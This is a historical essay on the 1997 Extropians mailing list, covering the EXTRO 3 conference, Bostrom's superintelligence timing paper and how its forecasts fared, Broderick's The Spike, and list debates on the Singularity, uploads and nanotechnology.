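# The Extropians mailing list in 1997: EXTRO 3 and the timing of superintelligence

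## The list and the EXTRO 3 conference

The Extropians list was the public email forum of the Extropy Institute, a small California organisation whose members expected technology to remove most of the limits on human life, including death. In 1997 they used the list to argue about when machines would become more intelligent than people and what would follow. Several regulars later became well known in the debate about artificial intelligence (AI). According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), four people from the list were still arguing with each other about AI online in January 2026.

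Max More, an English philosopher, was the Institute's president and edited its magazine, *Extropy*, which first appeared in 1988. *Extropy Institute information* (More, March 1997) described Extropians as people who use technology to overcome genetic, biological and cultural limits. More counted psychology and philosophy as technology. The main goals were longer life and higher intelligence, but he also wanted to leave the planet and develop artificial intelligence. The politics were libertarian. More listed "centralized, coercive governance" with death among the things people wrongly treat as inevitable, and the magazine's topics included how to abolish income tax.

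Outsiders found this easy to mock. In *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, McClellan (1995) described meeting a man in Los Angeles who was discussing the body he wanted after leaving his present one. The reference guide *alt.culture* called the Extropians a "mini-cult of fewer than 500 members" in an entry that Troyan (1997) copied to the list in *Re: Extropian cult listing*. Anyone could join the list by email, and AI was only one of its subjects. When a subscriber complained about the lack of technical discussion, More (1996) answered in *Extropians list archives* that the talk drifted between physics, neuroscience, computers, genetics and philosophy.

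### Shared reading and recurring names

Two texts supplied much of the vocabulary. One was Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), which also circulates as *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, presented the essay at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. He argued that technology was about to create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. Computers alone might produce such intelligence, but he also considered networks, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He based his timing on the steady improvement of computer hardware. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before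 2005 or after 2030.

The statistician I. J. Good set out the reasoning behind the Singularity in 1965. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beats people at all intellectual work would also beat them at designing machines, and its successors would be better still. Stanislaw Ulam used the word "Singularity" in 1958 when recalling a talk with John von Neumann about accelerating technology. Finney (1996), in *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, mistakenly told the list that Vinge had invented the word in his novel *Marooned in Realtime* to describe runaway intelligence. Vinge added the idea of a limit on what people can foresee. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) wrote that events beyond that point are "as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm". Some list members accepted runaway intelligence but rejected the limit on prediction.

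Superintelligence is a narrower term, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. His definition covers only ability, not how fast anyone reaches it or what it does to the world.

The other shared text was Eric Drexler's book *Engines of Creation* (1986), about nanotechnology. Drexler proposed machines small enough to put molecules in chosen positions and so build things atom by atom. If such a machine could also copy itself, the number of machines would double with each round of copying, and manufacturing would become very cheap. Self-copying machines could also spread destructively, a danger that list members called goo. Nanotechnology mattered to forecasts of AI because it could lead to enormously faster computers. It could also allow people to examine a brain in enough detail to make an upload, a copy of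 a particular person's brain that runs on a computer.

In December 1996 Anders Sandberg warned the list that the idea of the Singularity could lead to "cultishness, and passivity". Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the idea let people stop worrying about the far future and work on the near term. Eight months later, a professor who had read Yudkowsky's essay on the Singularity talked of retiring, and Yudkowsky (1997) conceded Sandberg's point in *Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0*.

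Both names come up constantly in the threads of 1997. Sandberg was a Swede in his mid-twenties working in computational neuroscience. Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer who turned 18 that year, wanted the Singularity to come soon; he now argues that building a superintelligence would kill everyone. Bostrom was at the London School of Economics and wrote the paper "How Long Before Superintelligence?". Robin Hanson, who applied economics to these questions, was writing from the California Institute of Technology in May and moving into an office in Berkeley by August. Hal Finney was a programmer who worked on the encryption software PGP, and *a double feature on the extropians*, a retrospective on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists him among the likely candidates for the inventor of Bitcoin. Dan Clemmensen was a regular in the Singularity threads. The Australian writer Damien Broderick published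 *The Spike* that year, a popular book named after his term for the Singularity.

### Two days in San Jose

EXTRO 3 took place on August 9 and 10, 1997, at the Doubletree Hotel in San Jose. According to the Extropy Institute's *Conferences & Summits*, Saturday's theme was the future of the body and brain, and Sunday's was "Future Infrastructure", which covered computers, communications and the economy. The Institute had held two earlier conferences. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the keynote in 1994, and Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, gave it in 1995.

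Nobody seems to have published a head count for EXTRO 3. More's June programme, *EXTRO conference on the future* (1997), promised over 200 people. On July 9, in *EXTRO 3: Last chance to register at lowest rates* (1997), More reported 63 registrations, some from as far away as Venezuela and Sweden, and still expected about 200. Three days before the opening, he put the number at almost 120 in *Re: Parties, anyone?* (1997) and hoped for more at the door. Because 200 was a forecast, 120 is probably the better guide to attendance.

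The fullest account comes from Darren Reynolds, a salesman from England who wrote to the list on both nights. On Saturday Gregory Stock spoke about engineering the human germline, which means making genetic changes that children inherit. Reynolds (1997), in *EXTRO-3: a former layabout from England writes*, found the talk convincing and noted Stock's report that most people asked in Thailand would enhance their offspring, while Americans strongly disliked the idea. Stephen Coles fared worse, because he told the audience to distrust medical advice without research behind it, then gave some and admitted under questioning that no research supported it.

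Sandberg's talk was about extending memory and intelligence. His word processor searched his old correspondence as he wrote and suggested relevant passages, and he felt this improved his work. Reynolds wondered the next day whether the computer had become part of Sandberg's intelligence. Sandberg's setup was a very modest form of one of Vinge's routes to greater-than-human intelligence, one that didn't require an artificial mind.

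Drexler gave the after-dinner keynote, "How to be Cautious and Conservative". Reynolds said he came because of Drexler but wrote almost nothing about the speech. He wrote more about cryonics, the freezing of people after legal death in the hope that later technology can revive them. More (1997), in *Re: EXTRO-3: a former layabout from England writes*, was delighted that both Drexler and Minsky announced at the conference that they had arranged for it. Reynolds, however, multiplied the extra years by the chance of getting them and judged that better food and exercise were a better use of the same money.

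On Sunday Mark Miller spoke about computer security as the future of law, and Alexander Chislenko argued that people had already become "fyborgs", because most of what they can do depends on things outside their bodies. Chislenko also said that flying robots are easier to build than ground robots, and that anonymous attackers might soon use them to kill. His warning about small armed drones has held up well. The Prometheus Project, which was raising money for research on suspended animation, hoped to make the procedure standard in hospitals within about twenty years of starting. Reynolds (1997), in *EXTRO-3: more from a former layabout*, doubted the timetable, and no hospital can yet suspend and revive a whole person.

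### The panel on the onset of AI

The session closest to the list's main quarrel was still unconfirmed in the April announcement, where More (1997) called it "AI: Speed of Development". By June its title was "AI Onset: Continuity or Singularity?". On June 12 More (1997) announced in *EXTRO 3: Minsky to join AI panel* that Minsky had agreed to chair the panel and was "very likely" to attend. Ten days later the programme still listed him as unconfirmed.

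Minsky did attend. Reynolds describes him chairing the panel, and Bishop (1997), in *my EXTRO 3 perspective*, reports greeting him on the Sunday and handing him a paper. The Institute's record lists four others on the panel: Hanson, the computer scientist Carl Feynman, the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle and the entrepreneur Peter Voss.

Everything known about the discussion comes from one paragraph by Reynolds, headed "AI Researchers Make No Progress (again)". He reported a general feeling that the field was getting nowhere. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion three months earlier, so the panel evidently did not take chess as a sign of general intelligence. Minsky proposed that the Singularity arrives when a machine can design a better machine of the same kind faster than people could. Hanson disagreed, but Reynolds did not write down why. Merkle proposed solving the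 problem with nanotechnology, and Reynolds could not tell whether he was joking. Reynolds did not record what Feynman or Voss said.

Reynolds thought Minsky's moment must be near, because computers already did most of the work of designing and building computers. This inference is weak, because Minsky's condition requires a machine that does all of that work. The design software of 1997 laid out and checked circuits very quickly, but engineers decided what to build and wrote the next version of the software.

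His test also doesn't settle the question in the panel's title. Suppose a machine needs one year to design its successor and people would need two. If each successor takes half as long as the one before, all the improvements fit into two years (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2), and the word "singularity" is apt. If every generation takes a full year and improves on the last by the same factor, the result is ordinary exponential growth. If improvements become harder to find, growth may slow. The first machine passes Minsky's test in all three cases, so the choice between continuity and singularity depends on how long the later generations take. It is unknown whether anyone on the panel said this.

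Nosek (1997), in *The conversations at extro3 were as valuable as the talks*, complained that EXTRO 3's packed schedule left too little time to talk, and Hanson (1997), in *Re: The conversations at extro3 were as valuable as the talks*, agreed. Hanson did not have the long conversations he had imagined, in which people work through a disagreement to the end, but meeting the others gave him a better idea of their personalities and so of how to read their emails.

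### The archive

Later readers have only the emails, and some of those are missing. The list began in 1991 and was private for its first five years, when subscribers needed an author's permission to pass a post on. Freeman (1996), in *History/archive of list*, said those posts would probably never appear in public, because somebody would have to ask a very large number of people for permission or take the blame for not asking. Hanson suggested that one volunteer collect everything and delete whatever lacked permission. More (1996), in *Re: Old Extropians Archives*, supported the plan and had almost all the posts on floppy disks. Three years later Yudkowsky, who thought the early posts were gone, compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, told him to relax because he still had practically all of them.

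The debates of 1997 are available in a public archive that opened in July 1996, though some text is missing. Conversion to web pages removed addresses and links, sometimes from the middle of a sentence. Yudkowsky's *Review of "The Spike"* (1997), for example, is missing the sender's address and the name of the place where he had looked for the book. More's April announcement of EXTRO 3 is missing its subject line and the ends of several lines, so some speakers' affiliations and titles are unreadable.

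A bigger difficulty is that the same few people keep appearing in the threads about superintelligence. When Hanson organised a debate on Vinge's idea in 1998, the 34 invitees he named in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* included More, Bostrom, Finney, Sandberg, Yudkowsky, Clemmensen, Broderick and Hanson himself. These members cared enough about the subject to post on it repeatedly, and their forecasts may well have been bolder than those of subscribers who only read.

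## Bostrom's "How Long Before Superintelligence?"

On October 5, two months after EXTRO 3, Nick Bostrom (1997) told the list in *Genius dogs* that he was writing a paper on why superintelligence might well arrive within 30 or 40 years, even without nanotechnology. He also meant to ask what a superintelligence might do and whether anyone could control it, but the finished paper, one of the most detailed forecasts to come out of the list, is almost entirely about timing.

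### Twenty poodles

The post was about whether a human brain, or a dog's, would become a superintelligence just by running fast enough. A patient person with enough scrap paper can carry out any computation that a computer can, by following the instructions one at a time. If a superintelligence's work is computation, a fast enough person could do it too, given the right program. Bostrom thought twenty poodles could do the same. Their owner would train them to press a paw in response to coloured lights, upload them to an enormous computer, and take a majority vote in case one got bored and made a mistake.

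Finney didn't think this answered the question. He objected that Bostrom had assumed a superintelligent program already existed, when writing it was the hard part, and that anyone with such a program would run it on a computer, not on dogs. He also objected that the intelligence would belong to the mind the program produced, and the dogs would be no smarter. Yudkowsky made this second objection too, less politely. Finney wanted to know whether someone who thought a million times faster, but reasoned no better, would count as a superintelligence. In 1996 he had argued that an average person would never discover general relativity, however long they worked at it. People now use "weak superintelligence" for a human-like mind that is only much faster, and "strong superintelligence" for one that is also better in kind.

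Bostrom conceded both points and hypothesized more boldly that an ordinary person who knew some programming could be taught in a week to program a superintelligence, given an arbitrarily powerful computer with cameras and robot arms. He suspected that a "universal intelligence algorithm" might fit on the back of an envelope, and that nobody had found it because it would be too slow to be useful. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published something close to this, a short formula called AIXI for an ideal learning agent. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and the versions that could run in principle are impractically slow.

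A year earlier Finney had asked the list a similar question about an infinitely fast computer, and the few people who answered thought they would need only days. Finney still couldn't see what the first program would be. One candidate was Tierra, in which small programs copy themselves and compete, but he feared it would fill the machine with creatures so tangled that their owner wouldn't notice if some were intelligent. Bostrom replied that an infinitely fast computer might not even be a consistent idea, because it could work out whether any given program ever finishes. Alan Turing proved that no ordinary computer can do this in every case.

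Finney then remembered that Eric Drexler had a plan for evolving intelligence by brute force. Clark (1997), in *Genius Dogs*, reposted an account of it and warned that it was third-hand. Drexler had apparently calculated that 10^38 instructions would simulate every brain from the first ones, 570 million years ago, to the arrival of humans. A nanotechnological computer the size of a factory would need about two years to run them. That is about 1.6 × 10^30 operations per second, a million trillion times the speed of the fastest computer of 1997.

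Finney objected that brains become intelligent because they have bodies and surroundings to cope with, and simulating these as well might multiply the work by 10,000 or 100,000. Clark thought a simplified world would do if it was logical and complicated enough. Bostrom agreed that the surroundings needn't be realistic, but he worried more that nobody knows how many runs of evolution it takes to produce intelligence. Drexler's 10^38 would be enough for one run, but Bostrom put the number of habitable planets at around 10^18, and only one is known to have produced intelligent life. Sandberg added that it seems to take an intelligence to recognise one, and that creatures which evolved by competing with each other might be clever only in their own world. Bostrom couldn't get a dependable date from brute force, so he based his paper on the brain instead.

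### Counting the brain's operations

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1997) estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to match a brain, then used Moore's law to work out when supercomputers would reach that speed. He made an upper and a lower estimate.

For the upper one he took 10^11 neurons, each with 5 × 10^3 synapses (connections to other neurons). Signals cross each synapse 100 times a second on average, and each signal carries about 5 bits:

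10^11 × 5 × 10^3 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17

Bostrom wrote the answer as 10^17 ops, although the figure is actually in bits per second. He assumed without argument that handling one bit takes one operation. He thought the true figure couldn't be much higher but might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together to make a signal stand out from the noise, and a computer would not need to copy each neuron.

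The lower estimate came from Hans Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*. He started with the retina because robots already had programs that did a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot's program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 ops. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 ops.

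Bostrom described this as a calculation by number of neurons, but Moravec had scaled up by size. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* Moravec recalled that he had once scaled up by neuron count and got a different figure, 10^13.

The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12 ops. Bostrom tried doubling times of 12 and 18 months, and the arithmetic comes out like this:

| Target (ops) | Doublings needed | Date if power doubles every 12 months | Date if power doubles every 18 months |
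|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 6.1 | start of 2004 | start of 2007 |
| 10^17 | 16.0 | start of 2014 | start of 2022 |
| 2.5 × 10^17 | 17.3 | spring of 2015 | start of 2024 |

Bostrom gave dates of 2004 to 2008 for the lower estimate and 2015 to 2024 for the upper. The upper dates fit 2.5 × 10^17, so he evidently used the figure he had before rounding. His 2008 looks a year too late, but he may have counted in whole doublings. Seven doublings end in December 2004 or June 2008, and eighteen end in December 2015 or December 2024, matching the years he gave.

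These dates are for the world's best supercomputers, and he allowed up to ten more years before AI researchers could use equally powerful machines. He also thought Moore's law had little predictive power after about 2012, but both dates for the upper estimate are later than that and depend on it.

### Software that learns

A fast enough computer still needs a program. Bostrom had little hope for projects such as CYC, whose staff had spent more than a decade entering facts and rules by hand. He wanted a machine that used the same basic principles as the brain and learned as a child does, from its surroundings and people.

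The usual way to train an artificial neural network was backpropagation, which compares the network's output with the correct answer and works backwards to adjust each connection. Bostrom thought it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly, because training time rose steeply with size. It also required a correct answer for every example, and he couldn't see where those answers would come from outside narrow tasks. He had more hope for Hebbian learning, which strengthens the connection between neurons that are active together and needs no correct answers.

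Bostrom argued that the brain does not depend on a vast amount of inborn wiring. If it did, programmers would have to copy that wiring piece by piece, and the plan would fail. When researchers redirected visual signals in newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, that part became sensitive to visual features. In people who lost their sight early in life, the visual cortex can process what their fingers feel when they read Braille. The cortex also has much the same structure in different regions and even in different species, and the human advantage over other apes evolved too quickly to contain much detailed design. Whales are a difficulty for this argument because their cortices are bigger than ours, yet they have nothing like human language. Bostrom replied that a few simple differences might account for that.

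The findings from ferrets and Braille readers are good evidence that much of the cortex organises itself. They bear on how much structure a programmer would have to copy, but don't show how long it would take to discover the brain's learning rules. Bostrom offered "a wild guess" that this would take fifteen years, until 2012. He based this mainly on how far computational neuroscience had come in the previous fifteen.

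An earlier version of the paper shows that the guess depended only loosely on the argument. In version 1.1, dated December 10, 1997, Bostrom (1997) called Hebbian learning perfectly scalable. In the published text he wrote only that it might scale better than backpropagation, and that it would probably need help from rewards and perhaps from rules not yet discovered. He kept the fifteen-year guess and the hardware figures, but removed the conclusion's claim that nanotechnology would quickly lead to superintelligence.

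Bostrom also expanded his discussion of the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. In both versions, he argued that AIs would help build better AIs and that one machine could copy another's skills without repeating the training. In the published paper, he added that an AI would get faster even if nobody improved its software, because the hardware would keep improving. This would lead to weak superintelligence, but slowly. At 18 months per doubling, a mind would take ten years to become a hundred times faster. His prediction that superintelligence would follow quickly therefore depends mostly on AIs improving AI. In *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, Bostrom (2000) admitted that improvements might become harder to find, and saw no clear way to predict whether they would. He expected people to build such machines whether or not anyone could guarantee that they would be harmless.

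### Computing power or knowledge

Bostrom also borrowed Moravec's explanation of why AI had disappointed people for so long. From the 1960s to about 1990, the computers that AI researchers could afford stayed at about 1 MIPS, roughly the power of an insect's brain, because budgets shrank as fast as computing got cheaper. By 1997 a personal computer could do more than 100 MIPS, and machines were starting to read text and recognise speech. Bostrom concluded that the cause of the old failures was going away. If Moravec's figure for the brain's computing power is even roughly right, early AI could not have reached human level on those computers, though it may have lacked other things as well.

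Moravec made the full argument in a paper that Bostrom (1998), in *ANNOUNCEMENT*, recommended to the list on March 23. Moravec predicted that cheap machines would be powerful enough to match a brain in the 2020s. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, found the paper encouraging but noticed a problem with its evidence. Moravec had shown that progress followed computer speed in chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had avoided these subjects because they thought computing power limited progress there. They had chosen problems they thought were limited by how much a program knew, and success at chess was no evidence about those problems.

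Moravec answered that the founders of AI had made a giant mistake by copying only the conscious surface of thought. He wrote that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second as well as "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge". Hanson asked whether faster computers would help anyone acquire that knowledge. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received 100 trillion operations per second, but he still thought computing power determined the pace of progress at the time.

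Hanson also asked why nobody fired most AI researchers and bought supercomputers for the rest, if hardware was what mattered. Moravec gave an example in which 1,000 researchers each have an ordinary workstation, computing costs halve every year, and human-level AI arrives in year 20. If ten researchers had the whole budget, they would get enough computing power in year 14. He doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error by then, since many discoveries depend on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson pointed out that if adding researchers never made them less productive, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap.

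Wlodzislaw Duch, a Polish specialist in computational intelligence, made the simpler objection that Japan's large Fifth Generation project of the 1980s had boasted about the speed of its machines but had achieved little. Moravec replied that a human brain is only about 1,000 times as large as a mouse's, while the computers of early AI had fallen short of a brain by a factor of a hundred million.

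Hanson was right that chess proved little about knowledge. But Moravec has done better on the larger question, because programs now use computing power to acquire most of their knowledge from enormous amounts of text. It helped that people had put so much writing on the web.

The commentators also disagreed about the brain. Sandberg doubted that the retina, which is flat and highly specialised, could stand in for the cortex, which is a dense three-dimensional network. He grouped the cortex's 30 billion cells into columns of 100 and rounded the result to 10^8 columns. If each column connects to one per cent of the others, there are 10^14 links, and 100 signals a second on each link gives 10^16 ops. Without the rounding, there are 3 × 10^8 columns and the total is 9 × 10^16, close to Bostrom's upper estimate. Sandberg also compared numbers of neurons and concluded that Moravec's figure might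 be 10 to 100 times too small. But Sandberg's numbers make it 10 to 100 times too large, because they give the brain only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and Moravec had used a factor of 100,000.

Moravec defended scaling by volume by arguing that two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice the size. He accepted that the retina might do more or less computing per unit of volume than the rest of the brain, so his figure could be too high or too low. He dismissed signal counts like Sandberg's because he thought only the final result of the computation mattered.

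Dan Clemmensen thought everyone was paying too little attention to special-purpose chips. Deep Blue had combined an ordinary computer with chips that only evaluated chess positions, and he suggested doing the same with chips that could be reprogrammed for other tasks. Moravec warned that such advantages rarely lasted because ordinary processors soon caught up, though he said special-purpose hardware had helped with graphics. Graphics chips later became the standard hardware for training neural networks. Moravec also wondered if "Microsoft or someone else" might one day give its researchers far more computing power. Microsoft later did this for OpenAI, which sped up progress much more than the "somewhat" he expected.

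### How the forecast has fared

The hardware forecast did well. In a postscript of August 2000, Bostrom thought progress was slightly ahead of schedule because IBM was planning a machine of more than 10^15 ops for about 2005. By October 2005, when he wrote another postscript, IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 ops. This was less than IBM had planned, but it exceeded his lower estimate within his forecast range of 2004 to 2008.

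When computers reached 10^17 operations per second depends on how one measures speed. In 2016 China's Sunway TaihuLight had a theoretical peak of 1.245 × 10^17 floating-point operations per second but reached 9.3 × 10^16 on the standard test, according to CIO's *U.S. to have 200-petaflop supercomputer by early 2018*. ServerWatch's *Top500 Supercomputer List Crowns New U.S. Champ* (2018) named the American machine Summit as the first to pass 10^17 on the test. TOP500's *June 2018* (2018) put its speed at 1.223 × 10^17. Japan's Fugaku passed the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10^17 in June 2020, near the middle of Bostrom's range. From December 1997 to June 2018 the record doubled about every 15 months, halfway between the two doubling times he assumed. Moravec's forecast of when cheap machines would arrive was also good. In January 2025 Nvidia began selling a graphics card for $1,999 with a peak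 speed of about 10^14 operations per second.

Nobody has settled how much computing a brain does. Joseph Carlsmith wrote *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded research on AI risk. He judged that 10^15 operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software. That figure is between Bostrom's two estimates, and supercomputers reached it in 2008. In his 2005 postscript, Bostrom mentioned that the requirement could be higher. The Blue Brain project was simulating a small piece of cortex in great detail, and he calculated that simulating a whole brain at that level would take 2 × 10^19 operations per second. Using the 10^11 neurons from his original paper makes the figure ten times higher.

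Bostrom was wrong about backpropagation. In 2012, the year he had guessed for understanding the brain's principles, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton used it to train a network of 650,000 neurons, which won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Today's language models, with hundreds of billions of connections or more, also learn by backpropagation. Training them to predict the next word in a text gets around the shortage of correct answers, because the text contains the answer. Later training adds rewards for good responses, which is nearer to what he had in mind. The software came from simple learning rules and a great deal of data, as he expected, but the main rule was the one he doubted, and nobody had to find out how the brain learns first.

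His doubt was reasonable given the machines of 1997. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020 and that is far weaker than current ones, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train. The fastest computer of December 1997 would have needed more than 6,000 years to do that many. A machine running at Bostrom's lower estimate would need about a century, and one at his upper estimate about five weeks. Both estimates are for running a mind that has already learned, so even a computer that matched the brain could be much too slow to train one the way GPT-3 was trained.

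In the abstract, Bostrom set out to make the case for superhuman AI within the first third of the century (by 2033). In his last postscript, from March 2008, he explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately, because someone could also make a case against. His own probability for superintelligence by 2033 was below 50 per cent, so treating the paper as a prediction for that date overstates his confidence, at least as of 2008.

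Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how long people should wait before developing superintelligence. He compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that for people alive now even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Several current forecasts are much earlier than 2033. In November, jefftk (2026) reported in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected an intelligence explosion to start in 2027. In an interview that Reed (2026) summarised, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thought superintelligence could arrive within two to three years.

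## The Spike, uploads and how abrupt the change would be

List members also argued about how suddenly superintelligence would change the world, the subject of Damien Broderick's book *The Spike*, which Reed Books published in Australia in mid-1997. Broderick argues that several technologies are improving at an accelerating rate, and that a graph of the change becomes almost vertical around the middle of the twenty-first century. He told one radio interviewer that within 50 years nanotechnology would destroy and remake the whole economy, genetic engineering would refit the body, and artificial aids smarter than people would extend the brain.

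According to Clemmensen, Broderick made the list's discussion of the Singularity the core of the book, made it much more coherent and added material on Moravec and Drexler. Broderick (1997) posted the book's index to the list in *SPIKE*. It has entries for More, Hanson, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Clemmensen, and for John K Clark under the name Pelagius.

### Curves that go vertical

Broderick knew that graphs like his had misled people before. In 1961 G. Harry Stine, an American rocket engineer and science fiction writer, accused other writers of timidity for ignoring what the curves showed. In a passage of the book that Broderick (1997) posted in *STINE*, Stine reads the trend in transport speed as promising nearly infinite speed by 1982. The trend in energy would give one person control of as much as the sun produces by 1981. Broderick worked out what even a near miss would cost. Pushing a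 100-ton ship to 99.99 per cent of the speed of light would take the energy of more than 220 million megatons of explosive. (The standard formula gives about 150 million, which doesn't help Stine much.)

Broderick thought Stine had gone wrong by treating four or five unrelated technologies as one curve. Athletes keep breaking records too, but nobody will ever run a mile in a tenth of a second. He still thought the Spike might be real, because many trends would continue until they had changed the world. This is a weak answer, since Stine's trends were also continuing when he wrote. In *Excerpts from The Spike*, from the 2001 edition, Broderick (2001) reported Vinge's admission that exponential growth in any single process eventually levels off. The Spike therefore needs some way for progress to speed up further progress. The feedback in Bostrom's paper, where AIs help build better AIs, would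 provide this. Stine's trends had no such feedback, because a faster rocket does not help anyone design the next one.

Near the end of the book, Broderick separates three meanings of "Singularity", which Yudkowsky listed as Transcension, Inflexion Point and Event Horizon. Transcension is the passage from human to greater-than-human intelligence. The Inflexion Point comes from the idea that growth follows an S-shaped logistic curve. *models of singularity extended abstract* (2011) describes it as the moment when growth stops accelerating and begins to slow. On the curve x = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0))), that moment is t0, when x is half its final value K. The Event Horizon, or "Prediction Horizon" in Broderick's index, is Vinge's limit on prediction.

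Any of these could happen without the others. Economic growth could peak while people were still the most intelligent beings on Earth, and some facts about a world of superintelligences might be predictable. Yudkowsky liked the distinction and firmly favored Transcension.

Yudkowsky's review, posted on August 12, was friendly, though he called the book wrong, as he thought any book about the future must be. He complained that Broderick had quoted his dramatic conclusions without the technical paragraphs behind them. He also disliked that Broderick had acted shocked by ideas he had long been reading on the list. Broderick replied that he had been writing about extreme technologies since before Yudkowsky was born, and that he had acted shocked for the sake of readers new to the subject.

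Yudkowsky's deeper objection was to describing life after the Singularity in human terms. He thought nobody could get it right, and that trying would be a waste of time even if they could. He thought people should work out how to reach the Singularity and leave the rest to their future selves. But different routes might lead to very different futures, and nobody can choose between them without some idea of where they lead. Yudkowsky now makes such forecasts himself when he warns about superintelligence.

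The press took less interest. In November, Broderick (1997) reported in *THE SPIKE reviewed* that there had been surprisingly few reviews, two of them "venomous and patronising", though a former politician had just written a more favourable one in *The Age*. Most radio interviewers were fascinated, but one in Perth listened to him describe the end of work and the rebuilding of the human body, then asked what people would be wearing in 2050. American publishers were reluctant. Broderick (1997) told the list in *The Spike, minting, uploads and me* that Cornell University Press found the book not academic enough and Simon & Schuster had a similar one coming out. An American edition appeared in 2001.

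### Spike or swell

Clemmensen summed up the disagreement behind the book as "spike" versus "swell". A spike is an abrupt change from the present civilisation to its successor, probably set off by a small group of people. A swell takes longer and involves more people in its early stages.

A sudden change could also be a broad one, however. Porter (1997), in *The Spike, nanotech, and a future scenario*, imagined nanotechnological machines spreading through all of society in months or even weeks. Most people might quit their jobs, and the confusion would end only when the first fast minds stepped in. Porter, who had just visited a nanotechnology company in Dallas, could imagine somebody making a basic version of such a machine by 2005 or even 2000, but nobody has made one yet.

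Clemmensen called himself the most radical believer on the list because in May 1996 he had predicted a Singularity within ten years. In January 2002 he admitted that the date was arbitrary but still believed he was right. The ten years ended in May 2006, and superintelligence had not yet been developed. Stanford hosted a conference on the subject that month, which Yudkowsky (2006) had advertised in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*.

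Clemmensen also defined the Singularity by Vinge's limit on prediction. On September 1 Bostrom objected that this makes the Singularity depend on who is looking and when. If he found a way to predict something meaningful about the future of intelligence, there would be no Singularity for him, even during an explosion of computing power. He wanted to keep "singularity" for the explosion and call the limit on prediction "the horizon". He also hoped the new name would make it harder to use the idea as an excuse for not thinking, which Drexler had warned against in his after-dinner speech at EXTRO 3.

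Clemmensen's own post supports Bostrom. Clemmensen wrote that he couldn't predict past the Singularity, then predicted that progress would soon reach the limits of physics and that present ideas of art, freedom and individuality would lose their meaning. The argument continued in July 1998, when Hanson offered a paper with mathematical predictions about life after the Singularity. Clemmensen enjoyed it but thought it depended on unsupported assumptions about what a superintelligence would want.

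### Whether the first power takes everything

If a few people could start the change, they might be able to shut everyone else out. List members argued about this in two threads, "Goo prophylaxis" and "Black Goo", in late August and early September. Finney had predicted bands of war zones, where goo and its opponents fought, with fairly stable regions between them. Bostrom replied that this assumed the first power with nanotechnology would not already have conquered the world, an assumption he found very dubious.

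Mark Grant, another subscriber, made fun of this by imagining Extropians who said the same about nuclear weapons in 1937 and gunpowder in 1337. Yudkowsky answered that nanotechnology, unlike gunpowder, could subdue an enemy within days. Nuclear weapons could have done it, he wrote, "but we didn't". He was right that the technologies differ, but the nuclear example shows that a country able to conquer the world may decide not to.

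Clark thought change would be so fast after the Singularity that the first attacker would hardly matter. In his example, a suicidal person releases "black goo", designed to destroy the world, at breakfast. By lunch it would be as outdated as a Stone Age weapon, and even a minute or two would be a very long time. Clark saw no reason for the acceleration ever to stop. YakWaxx, a subscriber known only by an email name, asked how anyone could then point to a moment and call it the Singularity. It's a good question, because a steady exponential curve looks steep ahead and flat behind from every point on it, so no moment stands out.

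Bostrom thought Clark had greatly overestimated the speed. Such an acceleration would need new hardware, and physically assembling it would take time even if superintelligence removed every delay in design. But if Clark was right, Bostrom said, a lead of a few seconds would be enough to rule the universe. He said the leader would actually be months ahead and could eliminate all competition.

Bostrom gave no evidence for the months. His two points are also in tension, because the value of a lead depends on its length relative to the time needed for a decisive improvement. A lead of three months is 90 generations of technology if each takes a day, but only half a generation if each takes six months, so slower hardware makes the lead less valuable. His conclusion depends on a claim he had made in an earlier reply to Feynman, that at some point even a slight advance would bring a huge military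 advantage.

Clemmensen worried about the period before superintelligence because people need days to years to design something, while goo might copy itself in minutes or hours. At one copy an hour, a single machine becomes about 17 million in a day and 280 trillion in two, so nobody would have time to design a defence after an attack. He wanted to bring about the Singularity before anyone could design such a weapon. He planned to have designs for nanotechnological computers ready when the first atom-by-atom builder arrived, then use those computers to get to superintelligence, though he didn't know how to do that last step.

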